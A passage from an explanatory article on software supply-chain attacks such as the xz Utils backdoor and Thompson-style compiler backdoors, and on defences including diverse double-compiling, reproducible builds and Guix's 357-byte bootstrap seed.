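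Debian regenerated the machine-written build scripts, but this did not protect it because the altered file was one of the inputs. Adrian attached that file to a message in *New supply-chain security tool*, a discussion on a mailing list about reproducible builds, and asked whether anyone would have spotted the malicious part without knowing it was there.

Jia Tan had also weakened some of the automatic testing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests free software with generated inputs, and from March 2023 it sent its bug reports on xz to Jia Tan. In July 2023 Jia Tan switched off, for those tests only, a feature that the backdoor later depended on. Cox notes that the July change may have been innocent, since the stated reason was a conflict with another testing tool.

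Soon after the release, the backdoor began causing memory errors, which Red Hat's systems reported from March 4 at the place where the hidden code started. Jia Tan published a fake fix on March 8. The real fix came a day later, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files, saying the new versions would be easier to reproduce.

Andres Freund, a software developer, had noticed that remote logins on his Debian machines used a lot of processor time, and he had also seen memory errors. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that an attempt to log in as a nonexistent user took 0.299 seconds with a clean liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. Both attempts ended with "Permission denied", so a functional check of the login program would have found nothing wrong. The extra half second came from the hidden code searching the program's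 memory for the functions it needed.

The attacker had tried to prevent this kind of investigation by keeping the backdoor inactive when somebody started the login program from an ordinary terminal or under certain debugging tools. At first, Freund therefore could not reproduce the slowdown outside the system's normal startup. He also assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, until he found the same code in the original archive.

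Freund alerted Debian on March 28, 33 days after the release of xz 5.6.0, and published his findings the next day. The two backdoored versions had reached Debian's testing branch and a beta version of Fedora, but few finished releases. The normal review process was not about to catch them. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the newer version the same day Freund alerted Debian.

On March 5, the developers of the component that connected OpenSSH to liblzma accepted a proposal, unrelated to the attack, to stop loading the library by default. The change would have kept the backdoor from reaching OpenSSH in distributions that adopted it, and Cox suggests that it made the attacker hurry.

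### Replacing the files after the build

In October 2026 an attacker bypassed the build of a command-line tool that OVHcloud, a French hosting company, publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026) reports that the attacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the downloadable executables of five existing versions with malware that searched the disk for passwords and keys.

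OVHcloud's tests and its scan for known vulnerabilities had run on the original files, not on their replacements. The repository was clean, so people who built the tool from source were safe. A customer reported the problem, and OVHcloud blocked the files 94 minutes after the attacker uploaded them. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers believe an attacker had controlled the developer's account since March. GitHub had an option that makes published releases unchangeable, but OVHcloud had not turned it on.

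### Why attackers rarely need a self-copying compiler

None of these attacks copied itself through a compiler, as Thompson's did. Induc came closest, spreading from one developer's tools to another's through the programs they compiled, and Lipovský thought that Thompson's lecture had influenced it. But Induc changed a library, not the compiler, so recompiling SysConst from its original source should have produced a clean unit. The other attacks only altered a build or its output, and they ended when somebody removed the altered tool or file.

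The attackers had little use for a backdoor that copies itself into new versions of a compiler, because so few people recompile their tools. Developers download Xcode or Visual Studio as a finished product, so a change to the download lasts as long as they keep using that copy. At SolarWinds, the attackers needed their malware, Sunspot, to run again whenever the build server restarted, and they used an ordinary scheduled task to start it each time.

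Many attackers also don't need their change to last. The OVHcloud malware could steal a developer's passwords within minutes of installation. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* reports that in August 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of three widely used libraries for the programming language Rust and made them depend on a malicious package. The package ran while developers were compiling their programs and searched their machines for passwords and keys. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes another attack, in which a leaked key that nobody had revoked was enough to publish a malicious release. A compiler backdoor takes much more skill than these attacks and gains little by comparison.

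However, the table includes only attacks that somebody discovered. Induc and xz were found because of the attackers' bugs and slow code, and EurekaLog's author worried in 2009 about similar viruses without such bugs. A well-made compiler backdoor would be harder to find than anything in the table, so its absence there is only weak evidence that nobody has built one.

| Case | What passed | What the attacker changed | What the hidden part did | How people found it, and when | Copied itself through build tools? |
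|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induc, 2009 | Source review, ordinary use, some antivirus scans | A compiled unit in Delphi's library | At first only spread; later versions downloaded malware | Crashes from a bug; perhaps after years | Yes, through a library, not the compiler |
| XcodeGhost, 2015 | Apple's app review | Unofficial copies of Xcode | Sent device details to a server | Chinese developers reported it; about six months | No |
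| ShadowHammer (games), 2019 | Digital signatures | The Visual Studio linker | Reported on the computer, ran further programs | Researchers looked for related malware; some months | No |
| SUNSPOT, 2020 | Source review, error-free builds | One source file, during each build | Opened a backdoor into customers' networks | FireEye investigated its own break-in; about ten months | No |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Repository review, archive signature, login tests | A build script in the release archive, with the payload in test files | Let the attacker run commands without logging in | Slow logins and memory errors; 33 days | No |
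| OVHcloud, 2026 | Tests and scans of the original build | Executables on the download page | Searched the disk for passwords and keys | A customer reported it; 94 minutes | No |

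## Diverse double-compiling

Installing a compiler from outside the infected line stops a backdoor like Thompson's from copying itself, but users must then trust the new compiler as completely as they trusted the old one. A second compiler is more useful as a check on the first. Henry Spencer, a Unix programmer, described such a check in a few sentences online in 1998. Wheeler recalls in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Spencer never pursued the idea and eventually forgot about it. Wheeler named it *diverse double-compiling* (DDC), worked out its assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

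Others had already suggested recompiling a suspect compiler with a different one to remove any hidden code, but according to Wheeler, none of them noticed that the result can be bit-for-bit identical to the original executable. This matters because it is easy to check whether two files are identical, while no general procedure can decide whether two different executables behave alike.

### The procedure

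Wheeler writes *c* for the executable of a compiler and *s* for its source code:

- *c_A* is the compiler under test, and *s_A* is the source code it supposedly came from.
- *c_P* is its parent, the compiler that supposedly translated *s_A* into *c_A*, and *s_P* is the parent's source code.
- *c_T* is a second compiler, which the defender trusts for this test and which can compile *s_P*.

If compile(*s*, *c*) stands for the executable that compiler *c* produces from source *s*, the maker's claim is that *c_A* = compile(*s_A*, *c_P*). The defender rebuilds the compiler without using *c_P*:

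1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = compile(*s_P*, *c_T*).
2. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: stage2 = compile(*s_A*, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with *c_A*, bit for bit.

These steps never run *c_A* or *c_P*, so code that exists only in those two executables has no way into stage2.

Often *s_P* and *s_A* are the same, because many makers compile a new compiler with itself so that it benefits from its own latest optimizations. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), first presented at a conference in 2005, covered only this case. Wheeler's dissertation also covers compilers with a different parent. For example, a C compiler written in Java and a Java compiler written in C might each build the other, and the defender can use *c_T* to break the loop.

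Wheeler recommends that defenders repeat the claimed build with the original tools before running DDC, and check that it produces *c_A*. Passing this check does not show that the compiler is clean, because a backdoored compiler can pass it too, as Cox's run of Thompson's code showed. But if the check fails, the defender does not yet know exactly how the maker built the compiler, and DDC would fail for the same reason even without a backdoor. Wheeler compares the check to the control in an experiment. He found that it often fails in practice, because many organizations do not record enough about their builds.

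### Why two different compilers can lead to the same file

Different compilers translate the same source into different executables, and DDC does not assume otherwise. Stage1 and *c_P* are usually very different files, and they may even be for different types of processor.

However, both are translations of *s_P*, so they should do the same thing when they run. Wheeler gives the example of a C program that calculates and prints 2+2. Two compilers will almost certainly produce different executables from it, but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another program. The source *s_P* determines which instructions the parent compiler writes for each line of *s_A*, so two faithful translations of *s_P* write the same bytes when they compile *s_A*.

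This is why DDC compiles twice. The first compilation removes the suspect parent, but its result, stage1, has the peculiarities of *c_T*, such as slow or bulky code. The second removes those peculiarities, because *c_T* affects stage1's own code but not the code stage1 generates.

### Three cases

Cox recorded that Thompson's compiler was 10,724 bytes when clean and 12,918 bytes when backdoored, and these sizes can be used in a worked example. Suppose a defender wants to test an installed copy of this compiler, which supposedly compiled itself, so that *s_P* = *s_A*. Suppose also that the defender keeps the file names the same.

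*The installed compiler has no backdoor.* The defender compiles the clean source with *c_T* and gets stage1, which might be 15,000 bytes long. Stage1 is a different file from *c_A*, but it behaves the same way because both follow the same source. When stage1 compiles that source, it produces the same 10,724 bytes as *c_A*.

*The installed compiler has the backdoor and* c_T *is clean.* *c_A* is 12,918 bytes long. Nobody runs it during the test, so it can't add its patterns to anything. Stage1 comes from clean source and a clean compiler, and stage2 is again the clean file of 10,724 bytes. *c_A* and stage2 differ, and the defender can compare them to see what *c_A* contains that does not come from the source.

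*Both compilers have the same backdoor.* When *c_T* compiles the source, it recognizes the code and inserts Thompson's. Stage1 therefore contains both patterns and inserts them again when it compiles the source. Stage2 is 12,918 bytes long and identical to *c_A*, so the backdoored compiler passes the check.

In the last case, the backdoor in *c_T* has to recognize the source of a different compiler and insert code that reproduces the backdoor in *c_A* byte for byte. The table adds three cases in which the backdoor in *c_T* does not meet these conditions.

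| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Stage2 | Comparison | Verdict on *c_A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | clean | clean | match | correct |
| backdoored | clean | clean | mismatch | correct |
| backdoored | same backdoor | backdoored | match | wrong |
| honest | backdoor that attacks this compiler | backdoored | mismatch | false alarm |
| backdoored | different backdoor that attacks this compiler | backdoored differently | mismatch | correct |
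| honest | backdoor that attacks only other programs | clean | match | correct |

Cox writes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that a match means the two compilers are either both clean or both backdoored in the same way. The defender does not need to know beforehand which compiler is suspect, but a mismatch does not reveal which one is at fault.

### What the proofs establish

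Wheeler wrote the argument in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematical statements. A program called Prover9 found three proofs, and a separate checker verified every step.

The main theorem is that if stage2 and *c_A* are identical, then *c_A* corresponds exactly to *s_A*. The proof is short:

1. Assume that *c_T* translates *s_P* accurately.
2. Assume that *s_P*, once somebody has translated it accurately, is a compiler that translates *s_A* accurately.
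3. Stage1 is an accurate translation of *s_P*, so it translates *s_A* accurately.
4. Whatever an accurate compiler produces from a source corresponds to that source, so stage2 corresponds to *s_A*.
5. If *c_A* is the same file as stage2, it corresponds to *s_A* too.

The theorem would hold however the maker produced *c_A*, even if *c_A* were random bytes that happened to equal stage2.

The main theorem would be useless if honest compilers usually failed the comparison. So Wheeler also proved that stage2 and *c_A* are always identical under normal conditions. Apart from definitions, the conditions are:

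- *c_T* translates *s_P* accurately. In particular, it has no trigger that fires on *s_P* and affects the result.
- The maker really did produce *c_A* by compiling *s_A* with *c_P*.
- *c_P* corresponds to *s_P*. The remaining proof derives this from the assumption that an accurate "grandparent" compiler translated *s_P* into *c_P*.
- *s_P* describes a compiler that is deterministic and portable, at least when it compiles *s_A*.

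A *deterministic* compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A compiler that chooses between two optimizations at random is not deterministic, unless the user can fix the random numbers, as GCC (the GNU project's compiler) allows. Some Java compilers have sorted parts of their output by memory address, which can change from run to run. A *portable* program's result does not depend on choices that the programming language leaves open. For example, C only guarantees that its basic integer type can hold 16-bit numbers, so a program that adds 1 to 2,147,483,648 may give different answers with two correct compilers. If *s_P* relied on such a calculation, stage1 and *c_P* could write different bytes even though nobody had tampered with any compiler.

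The trusted compiler does not need to be deterministic, because even if it produced a different stage1 each time, every stage1 would still produce the same stage2.

If the files differ, at least one of the conditions is false, but the proof does not show which one. The cause could be a backdoor in *c_A*, a backdoor in *c_T*, an ordinary bug or the wrong version of the source. A compiler can also correspond to its source and still differ from stage2, for instance because the maker built it with another honest compiler, so the converse of the main theorem is false.

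The proofs also assume that the defender has the real *c_A*, the real source files and a comparison program that works. An attacker who controls the operating system could show a clean file to any program that reads the compiler, but execute a different file whenever somebody runs the compiler. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the machine down and read its disk without using the suspect operating system.

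The trusted compiler *c_T* can have many bugs and even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this test. It only has to support the parts of its programming language that *s_P* uses, including any nonstandard extensions.

### Choosing the second compiler after the attack

An attacker has to decide which compilers to corrupt, and how, before anybody runs the test. The defender chooses *c_T* later and can keep the choice secret. Suppose 20 compilers can compile *s_P* and an attacker has put the matching backdoor into 5 of them. A defender who picks one at random has a 25% chance of picking a corrupted one. If the defender repeats the test with three different compilers picked at random, the attacker escapes detection only if all three are corrupted, which has a probability of (5 × 4 × 3)/(20 × 19 × 18), or 0.9%.

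The defender can do better than pick at random:

- *Write a new compiler.* It only has to compile one program and can be extremely slow, so it can be small enough for somebody to review thoroughly. Its owner can also keep it secret, so that an attacker never gets a chance to corrupt it.
- *Use an old compiler.* One that predates *c_A* and *c_P* is unlikely to contain a trigger for source code that nobody had written yet. The defender has to make sure that the copy is really old, for example by comparing copies that different people have kept.
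- *Use a different computer and operating system.* This also guards against a backdoor in the system around the compiler.
- *Rewrite the source without changing its meaning.* Thompson's code looked for exact lines of text, so renaming a few variables could have been enough to defeat it.

The defender can lose much of this advantage by using a *c_T* that was once compiled with *c_A*. If a defender wrote a new C compiler to test GCC but compiled it with GCC, a backdoor in GCC could get into both compilers. The backdoor would have to recognize a compiler that its author had never seen, which is difficult. But Wheeler points out that it could be placed in the routines for reading and writing files, and activate only when a program processes the source of *c_A*. He therefore recommends a *c_T* that neither *c_A* nor *c_P* has ever compiled, even in its earliest versions.

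Even a defender who trusts *c_T* has reasons to use it only as a check. A small compiler chosen for a single test may be too slow and limited for daily work. More importantly, using *c_T* for everything would recreate the original problem, because anyone who corrupted it could corrupt every program built with it. When *c_T* is only a check, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and other people can repeat the test years later with compilers of their own choice.

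### Demonstrations

Wheeler's first test, in the 2005 paper, was on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), a small compiler by Fabrice Bellard that grew out of an entry in a contest for obscure C programs. He used GCC as *c_T*. The first comparison failed, and after much work he traced the failure to two defects in tcc:

- Machine instructions can store small constants in a short form. The code in tcc that decided whether a constant would fit relied on a number conversion that tcc itself translated wrongly. So a copy of tcc that GCC had compiled chose the short form in some places where a copy that tcc had compiled chose the long one. The instructions did the same thing, but the bytes were different.
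- tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes of space and never set the other two. They contained whatever happened to be in memory.

Wheeler changed the few lines involved, repeated the test, and got identical files. However, GCC had also compiled the first version of tcc in the chain that led to the compiler under test, so a backdoor in GCC that attacked tcc could have entered both sides of the comparison. The test showed that the procedure can work on a real compiler, but it was weak evidence that this copy of tcc was clean.

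To test DDC on a real backdoor, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers that Goerigk had written to study the attack. One was clean, and the other inserted a backdoor when it compiled a login program. Both translated an ordinary test program correctly, and both reproduced themselves exactly when they compiled the clean compiler's source. Wheeler then ran DDC with a widely available Lisp system as *c_T*. Stage2 was identical to the clean compiler and different from the corrupted one. The differences included code that compared the input with the text of a login program, which no compiler has a reason to do. Wheeler knew in advance which compiler was corrupted, but the procedure did not use that knowledge.

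The largest test was on the C compiler in GCC. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to reproduce the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. They failed because the Fedora project had not recorded everything about its build. Wheeler then built a copy of GCC 3.0.4 himself and tested it with Intel's C compiler as *c_T*. He chose this old version partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile the newer ones he tried.

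At first the files did not match. GCC builds itself in several rounds, and each round is supposed to recompile everything with the compiler from the round before. But the build script copied one library, libiberty, from one round to the next without recompiling it, so the finished GCC contained code from two different compilers. Wheeler took a long time to find this, though he later noticed a hint about it in GCC's documentation. After he forced the script to recompile the library, all the files matched. He also had to use a folder with the same name for both builds, because GCC stores the name in its executable.

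This showed that DDC can work on a large, widely used compiler, but it did not show that the copies of GCC people had installed were free of backdoors. The test also did not cover the assembler, linker, standard C library or operating system, which Wheeler assumed were trustworthy.

In the tests on tcc and GCC, every mismatch had an innocent cause. A mismatch is therefore not proof of an attack, but ruling one out takes a lot of work. An attacker might hope that defenders used to harmless mismatches will stop investigating them.

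### How independent two compilers are

A pass is convincing only if *c_T* is unlikely to share a backdoor with *c_A*. An experiment from 1986 gives reason for caution about such claims. At the time, some engineers recommended *N-version programming* for critical software, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. The method assumes that the versions fail independently.

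John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with programs that different developers had written to the same specification. As Wheeler reports, they ran the programs on one million test inputs, which they equated to about twenty years of operation if an unusual event occurs every ten minutes. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it than they would have been if the failures were independent. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in a thousand. They would fail together on one input in a million if their failures were independent, but on one in a thousand if both failed only on the same difficult inputs.

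A member of Wheeler's dissertation committee asked him how DDC differs from this, and he gave several answers:

- Knight and Leveson studied honest mistakes by people who were trying to write the same program. DDC looks for a compiler that somebody has deliberately written to do something else. A self-copying backdoor takes clever programming, so two teams will hardly write the same one by accident.
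- The same backdoor is also unlikely to be in *c_T* on purpose, because the defender has chosen a compiler that gives good reason to believe otherwise.
- The programs in the experiment had to agree on a huge range of inputs. In DDC only one pair of inputs matters, *s_P* and *s_A*.

He accepts that the experiment applies directly in one situation, when both compilers accidentally mistranslate the source in the same way. DDC would miss such a bug. He considers this rare for mature compilers, which have usually passed large test suites, and it does not affect the search for deliberate backdoors.

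The answer about accidents is convincing, but the answer about deliberate backdoors mostly restates the assumption that *c_T* is trustworthy. In the experiment, the failures probably coincided because some inputs were difficult for everybody. Backdoors could coincide for other reasons, for example because one attacker had access to both compilers or because a common ancestor infected both. Having separate authors doesn't protect against this if both compilers come from the same download server, so the defender has to consider who could have tampered with each one.

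A pass is weaker evidence that *c_A* is clean if *c_T* is likely to have a matching backdoor. Let *a* be the probability, before the test, that *c_A* has a backdoor, and let *q* be the probability that *c_T* has the matching one if *c_A* does. If every honest compiler passes, a compiler that passes has a backdoor with probability *aq*/(*aq* + 1 − *a*). If *a* is 1% and *q* is one in a thousand, a pass reduces the probability to about 1 in 100,000. If *q* is instead 50%, because the two compilers are close relatives, a pass reduces it only to about 1 in 200.

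As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of DDC on an executable outside his own work was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler and an interpreter for the language Scheme. The operating system GNU Guix uses Mes as an early step in building all its software from source. The Mes developers compiled it on three Linux distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three different major versions of GCC, and got a bit-for-bit identical Mes compiler each time. They later got the same result with tcc, though Wheeler calls the details of that test sketchy.

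Wheeler welcomed the result but cautioned that it adds only limited confidence. The three GCC tests used versions of the same compiler, and the distributions share many components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. A backdoor that had copied itself through successive versions of GCC could have been present in all three, so *q* is not small. The developers hoped to repeat the test with a more varied set of compilers.

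Other examples are scarce. Wheeler lists a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz, who built a self-copying compiler backdoor to steal Bitcoin in a hypothetical scenario and used DDC as the defense. Wheeler also cites a story that the programmer Mike Stute posted online. Stute spent 15 days trying to modify a program that kept displaying hidden messages before he found that a former graduate student had altered the compiler. Recompiling the compiler from source did not help, because the altered version inserted its changes into the new one. The altered compiler also added a secret password to the login program. The story rests on Stute's own account, but if it is accurate, this was a malicious attack of the kind Thompson described, and DDC with an outside compiler could have exposed it.

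### What a pass leaves open

A compiler that passes DDC does what its source specifies, but the source itself may specify something harmful. In 2016, users discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was adding poorly documented telemetry calls by default to the programs it compiled. Wheeler gives this as an example of something DDC would typically not detect. Presumably the calls came from Microsoft's own source code, so a compiler faithfully rebuilt from that source would add them too. DDC also misses ordinary bugs in the source, because stage2 and *c_A* will both have them and the files will match.

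Diverse double-compiling lets defenders look for problems by reading source code, which programmers do every day, instead of millions of machine instructions.

Defenders have to read the source of the parent as well. Suppose an attacker adds Thompson's two patterns openly to the source of version 2 of a compiler and deletes them from the source of version 3. The maker compiles version 3 with version 2, so version 3's executable contains the backdoor although its source is clean. If the defender runs DDC on version 3 with version 2 as the parent, *c_T* faithfully translates the malicious *s_P*. Stage1 then inserts the backdoor into stage2, and the files match. This does not contradict the main theorem, because *s_P* is not the source of an accurate compiler, as step 2 of the proof requires. But a reviewer who read only the latest source would find nothing. When the parent is an older version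 of the same compiler, it is enough to read one source in full and then the differences between the two.

A pass also applies only to the exact files the defender compared. Another copy of the same version may be different, so Wheeler suggests publishing fingerprints of the tested executable and its source, which other people can check against their own copies. The defender can include the assembler, the linker and even the operating system in the test by treating them as parts of *c_A*, but then needs the source code for all of them, and somebody has to review it. The processor remains outside the comparison unless somebody finds a way to compare chips as well.

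## Reproducible builds and bootstrapping from a small seed

DDC compares files bit for bit, so it needs builds that other people can repeat exactly. Wheeler did not have such a build for Fedora's copy of GCC. A build is *reproducible* if the same source and tools always produce the same bits. Anyone can then rebuild a program, whether or not it is a compiler, and compare the result with the file that users download.

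### Why the same source gives different bits

If a build gives varying results, something the developers did not think of as an input is affecting it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, for example, two copies differ in six bytes because the stored file name was based on ccevil.c in one and cc.c in the other. The bytes are "evil.o" in the first copy and ".o" followed by four zero bytes in the second.

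Modern builds have many such inputs. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) describes how the Go developers removed them one by one from the build of Go's own compiler and tools. Debian has done similar work on thousands of packages (IlSoftware.it, *Debian 14 introdurrà pacchetti completamente riproducibili*).

| Unplanned input | How it gets into the result | How projects remove it |
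|---|---|---|
| Current time | Archives record when each file last changed | Use a fixed time that belongs to the version of the source |
| Folder name | Debugging information contains the full path of the source | Cut the path down to the part inside the project |
| User account | Archives record who owned each file | Clear the field |
| File order | The archive follows whatever order the system lists the files in | Sort the files first |
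| Timing | Parts of the compiler run in parallel and finish in varying order | Sort their results before writing them |

Other causes are harder to spot. The Go compiler sorts lists of variables, and a sorting routine may put two equal items in either order. If two versions of Go sort differently, both can correctly compile the source of a new compiler, but the resulting compilers may output different bytes. The developers solved this by copying the new version's sorting code into the source that the old version compiles.

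Nobody outside Google can reproduce a digital signature made with Google's secret key. Macs won't run the Go tools without a signature, so the Go project's checking program strips the signatures before it compares the files.

### What an independent rebuild detects

If an attacker tampers with a build machine or replaces a finished file, a rebuild on a clean machine gives a different file. The OVHcloud malware would have failed this comparison. Sunspot altered the source only on SolarWinds's build server, so a server without Sunspot would have produced a different version of Orion. Only SolarWinds could have done this check, since its customers did not have the source.

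Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that reproducible builds have a side benefit. Because developers have to record which tools they used, they can see which programs a tool built if it later turns out to be compromised, even if nobody has compared the builds bit for bit.

Rebuilding a package on a second machine does not expose a backdoor if both machines use the same compromised tools, because the malicious code appears again and the files match. Cox therefore checked Ubuntu's package of Go 1.21.0 on a Mac, without any Ubuntu software. After he copied two of Ubuntu's build settings, every executable he could compare matched bit for bit. The remaining differences, such as missing documentation and a picture with a new timestamp, looked harmless. The comparison did not cover two build programs in Ubuntu's package that the standard Go download leaves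 out.

Since version 1.21, released in 2023, the source code has been the only input that affects the Go tools. The developers build each release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine and publish it only if the results are identical. They also publish a program, gorebuild, that rebuilds the current versions and compares them with the files on the download page. Go (2026) posts the results every day, with a short script anyone can run to repeat the check.

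All this comes from the Go project itself, but *verifying go reproducible builds* reports an outside check and concludes that a compiler backdoor is vanishingly unlikely. The check built Go 1.4.3, which is written in C, and used it to build 1.17.13 and then 1.20.14. The result was the same bytes every time, on both Debian and Amazon Linux and with both GCC and Clang as the C compiler.

This is close to DDC, and it deals with much of the remaining worry about Go, which is that somebody must trust the C compiler at the start of the sequence. It is stronger evidence than the GNU Mes test with three versions of GCC, because Clang is a separate compiler. Clang and GCC are not fully independent, though, if a distribution compiled its copy of Clang with GCC.

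### How far distributions have got

According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), since May 2026 Debian has kept new packages out of *testing*, the branch that becomes the next release, if they can't be reproduced. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package irreproducible. Packages already in testing that were never reproducible can stay. IlSoftware.it lists the Linux kernel, GCC and GRUB, the program that starts the operating system, among the packages that still vary between builds. Hidden code would do some of the most harm in these packages.

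In June 2026 the Reproducible Builds project counted 36,485 packages in testing, or 95.4%, as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Another 1,256 (3.3%) gave varying results, and 353 failed to build.

The headline percentage can drop sharply when many packages fail to compile. OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a news report from May, gives 75.7% for the same branch because 21% of the packages did not compile. Among packages that did compile, about 96% were reproducible in May and about 97% in June. The figure for Debian 13, released in August 2025, is 96.9%.

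Progress elsewhere is less even. kpcyrd (2026) found in *Guidelines for reproducible Go binaries* that about 89% of a set of Arch Linux packages written in Rust were reproducible, apparently some 20 percentage points higher than for Go programs. So a reproducible compiler does not guarantee reproducible programs. Cannon reports that PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, has no defined way to do reproducible builds.

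These percentages also count packages that somebody could check, whether or not anyone has. Cox notes that people could have reproduced earlier versions of Go with significant effort, but that probably nobody did.

### Guix and the 357-byte seed

Every rebuild starts with an existing executable. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) defines a distribution's *bootstrap seed* as the small set of existing executables from which it is built. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that distributions such as Debian have traditionally built each new GCC with the GCC from their previous release. Thompson's backdoor needs this kind of closed loop, in which each compiler builds its successor.

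Instead of checking the starting compiler against another one, the developers of GNU Guix have tried to make the seed so small that a person can read it. Their seed was originally about 250 MB, which Guix called "practically non-auditable". They halved it, reduced it to about 60 MB, and in 2023 replaced the remaining compiler executables with a program of 357 bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes the sequence, which in outline runs as follows:

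1. The seed program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes each pair as one byte. The digits 58, for example, become the byte that a PC processor executes as "take a value off the stack".
2. With hex0, the build makes hex1 and then hex2, which let a programmer refer to places in a program by label instead of working out addresses by hand. Next comes M0, a simple assembler.
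3. A compiler for a small part of C, written in assembly language, leads to M2-Planet, which compiles a somewhat larger part.
4. M2-Planet compiles the Scheme interpreter of GNU Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. The interpreter runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme.
5. MesCC compiles tcc.
6. With tcc, the build makes GCC 2.95.3, an old version, and continues through later versions to the current GCC. The rest of Guix follows, more than 22,000 packages in all.

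The first step does not need an assembler or a compiler, because the source of hex0 is a list of its own bytes in hexadecimal. Deleting the comments and converting the digits to bytes produces the executable. The Guix project argues that this makes it fair to count the 357 bytes as source code. The reader still has to check that the instructions match the comments, but there are only 714 digits to read.

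The sequence passes through old versions of GCC and the GNU C library because a tiny C compiler cannot build the new ones. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. Bootstrapping is harder on RISC-V, a newer type of processor, because GCC 2.95.3 does not support it and the first versions of GCC that do are written in C++. The developers therefore had to add RISC-V support to the older GCC 4.6.5. When they announced the 357-byte seed, it worked only on PC processors.

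The developers also acknowledge that Guix still used a 25 MiB executable of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to run the first build steps. That executable is about 73,000 times the size of the seed. They list the Linux kernel, on which everything runs, as another open problem.

### Starting from the shell

In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau announced his master's thesis, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*. It uses the *shell*, a program on most computers that runs commands a user types or stores in a script. POSIX is the standard that describes how Unix shells should behave. Huberdeau's compiler, pnut-sh, is written in C and translates C into readable shell scripts. It can therefore translate itself, producing a C compiler as a text file that any standard shell can run.

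That script can't compile tcc directly, because some features of C have no good equivalent in a shell script. udem-dlteam's *Pnut*, the project's documentation, describes an intermediate compiler, pnut-exe, which is written in the part of C that pnut-sh supports and produces ordinary machine code:

1. The script translates pnut-exe into a second shell script.
2. The second script compiles pnut-exe again, this time into a fast executable.
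3. The executable compiles tcc, which can then lead to GCC.

The seed script is much longer than hex0. Version 1.0 has 6,226 lines, and udem-dlteam's *Releases* reports that someone compared every line with the original C source in about ten hours. But it takes few steps to get from the script to tcc, and the same script works on any type of computer that has a shell. So far, the executables it leads to are for PC processors.

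Huberdeau (2026) wrote in a February mailing-list message, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, that pnut could build tcc but that he was still packaging the steps so that others could repeat them. According to the project's documentation, the automatic script for tcc and GCC is also unfinished.

In a chat about bootstrapping recorded in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), a participant objected that all the POSIX shells he knew were written in C and had been compiled by a C compiler, so the circular dependency remained. Huberdeau answered that there are many independently developed shells, and that people can run the build on several of them and compare the results, as in DDC. He added that pnut can produce the same tcc executable, bit for bit, as live-bootstrap, a separate project that builds a compiler and the rest of a system from a tiny seed.

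Comparing shells makes an attack harder, because the attacker would have to alter one shell to recognize Huberdeau's script and change its output, and alter every other shell in the comparison to match. But if one distribution compiled bash, dash and ksh with the same GCC, a backdoor in that GCC could in principle have reached all of them. Shells from different operating systems would make a better test. The match with live-bootstrap is likewise valuable because the two projects start from such different seeds.

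### How the two routes compare with DDC

The methods work best together. A reproducible build produces files that DDC can compare, and a compiler bootstrapped from a small seed is a good choice for DDC's second compiler because the compiler under test was not used to build it.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuild | The source, a record of the tools, and a separate machine | Developers must remove every unplanned input, and somebody must keep rebuilding | Backdoors in tools that both builds share |
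| Small seed | A seed that a person can read, and source code for every later stage | Years of work, partly repeated for each type of processor | The program that runs the first steps, such as Guile or the shell |
| DDC | A second compiler that can compile the parent's source, and a deterministic parent | Tracing harmless mismatches | A backdoor that both compilers share |

All three also rely on a kernel and a processor. Even hex0 uses the kernel to read its input and write its output, so a tampered kernel could give it different bytes or change the result before it reaches the disk. Rebuilding on machines with different kernels and processors makes such an attack much harder, because both machines would have to introduce the same change. This is partly why Cox's comparison of a Mac build with Ubuntu's files was useful.

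None of these methods helps if the source itself is malicious. A faithful rebuild of xz 5.6.0 from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the attacker's script and test files were among the build inputs.

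## Source code written to mislead its reviewers

A rebuild or a double compilation can show that an executable matches its source code, but a reviewer still has to read and understand the source. Underhanded code is written to mislead that reviewer by looking correct while misbehaving on purpose. If the reviewer finds the flaw, the author can claim it was an honest mistake.

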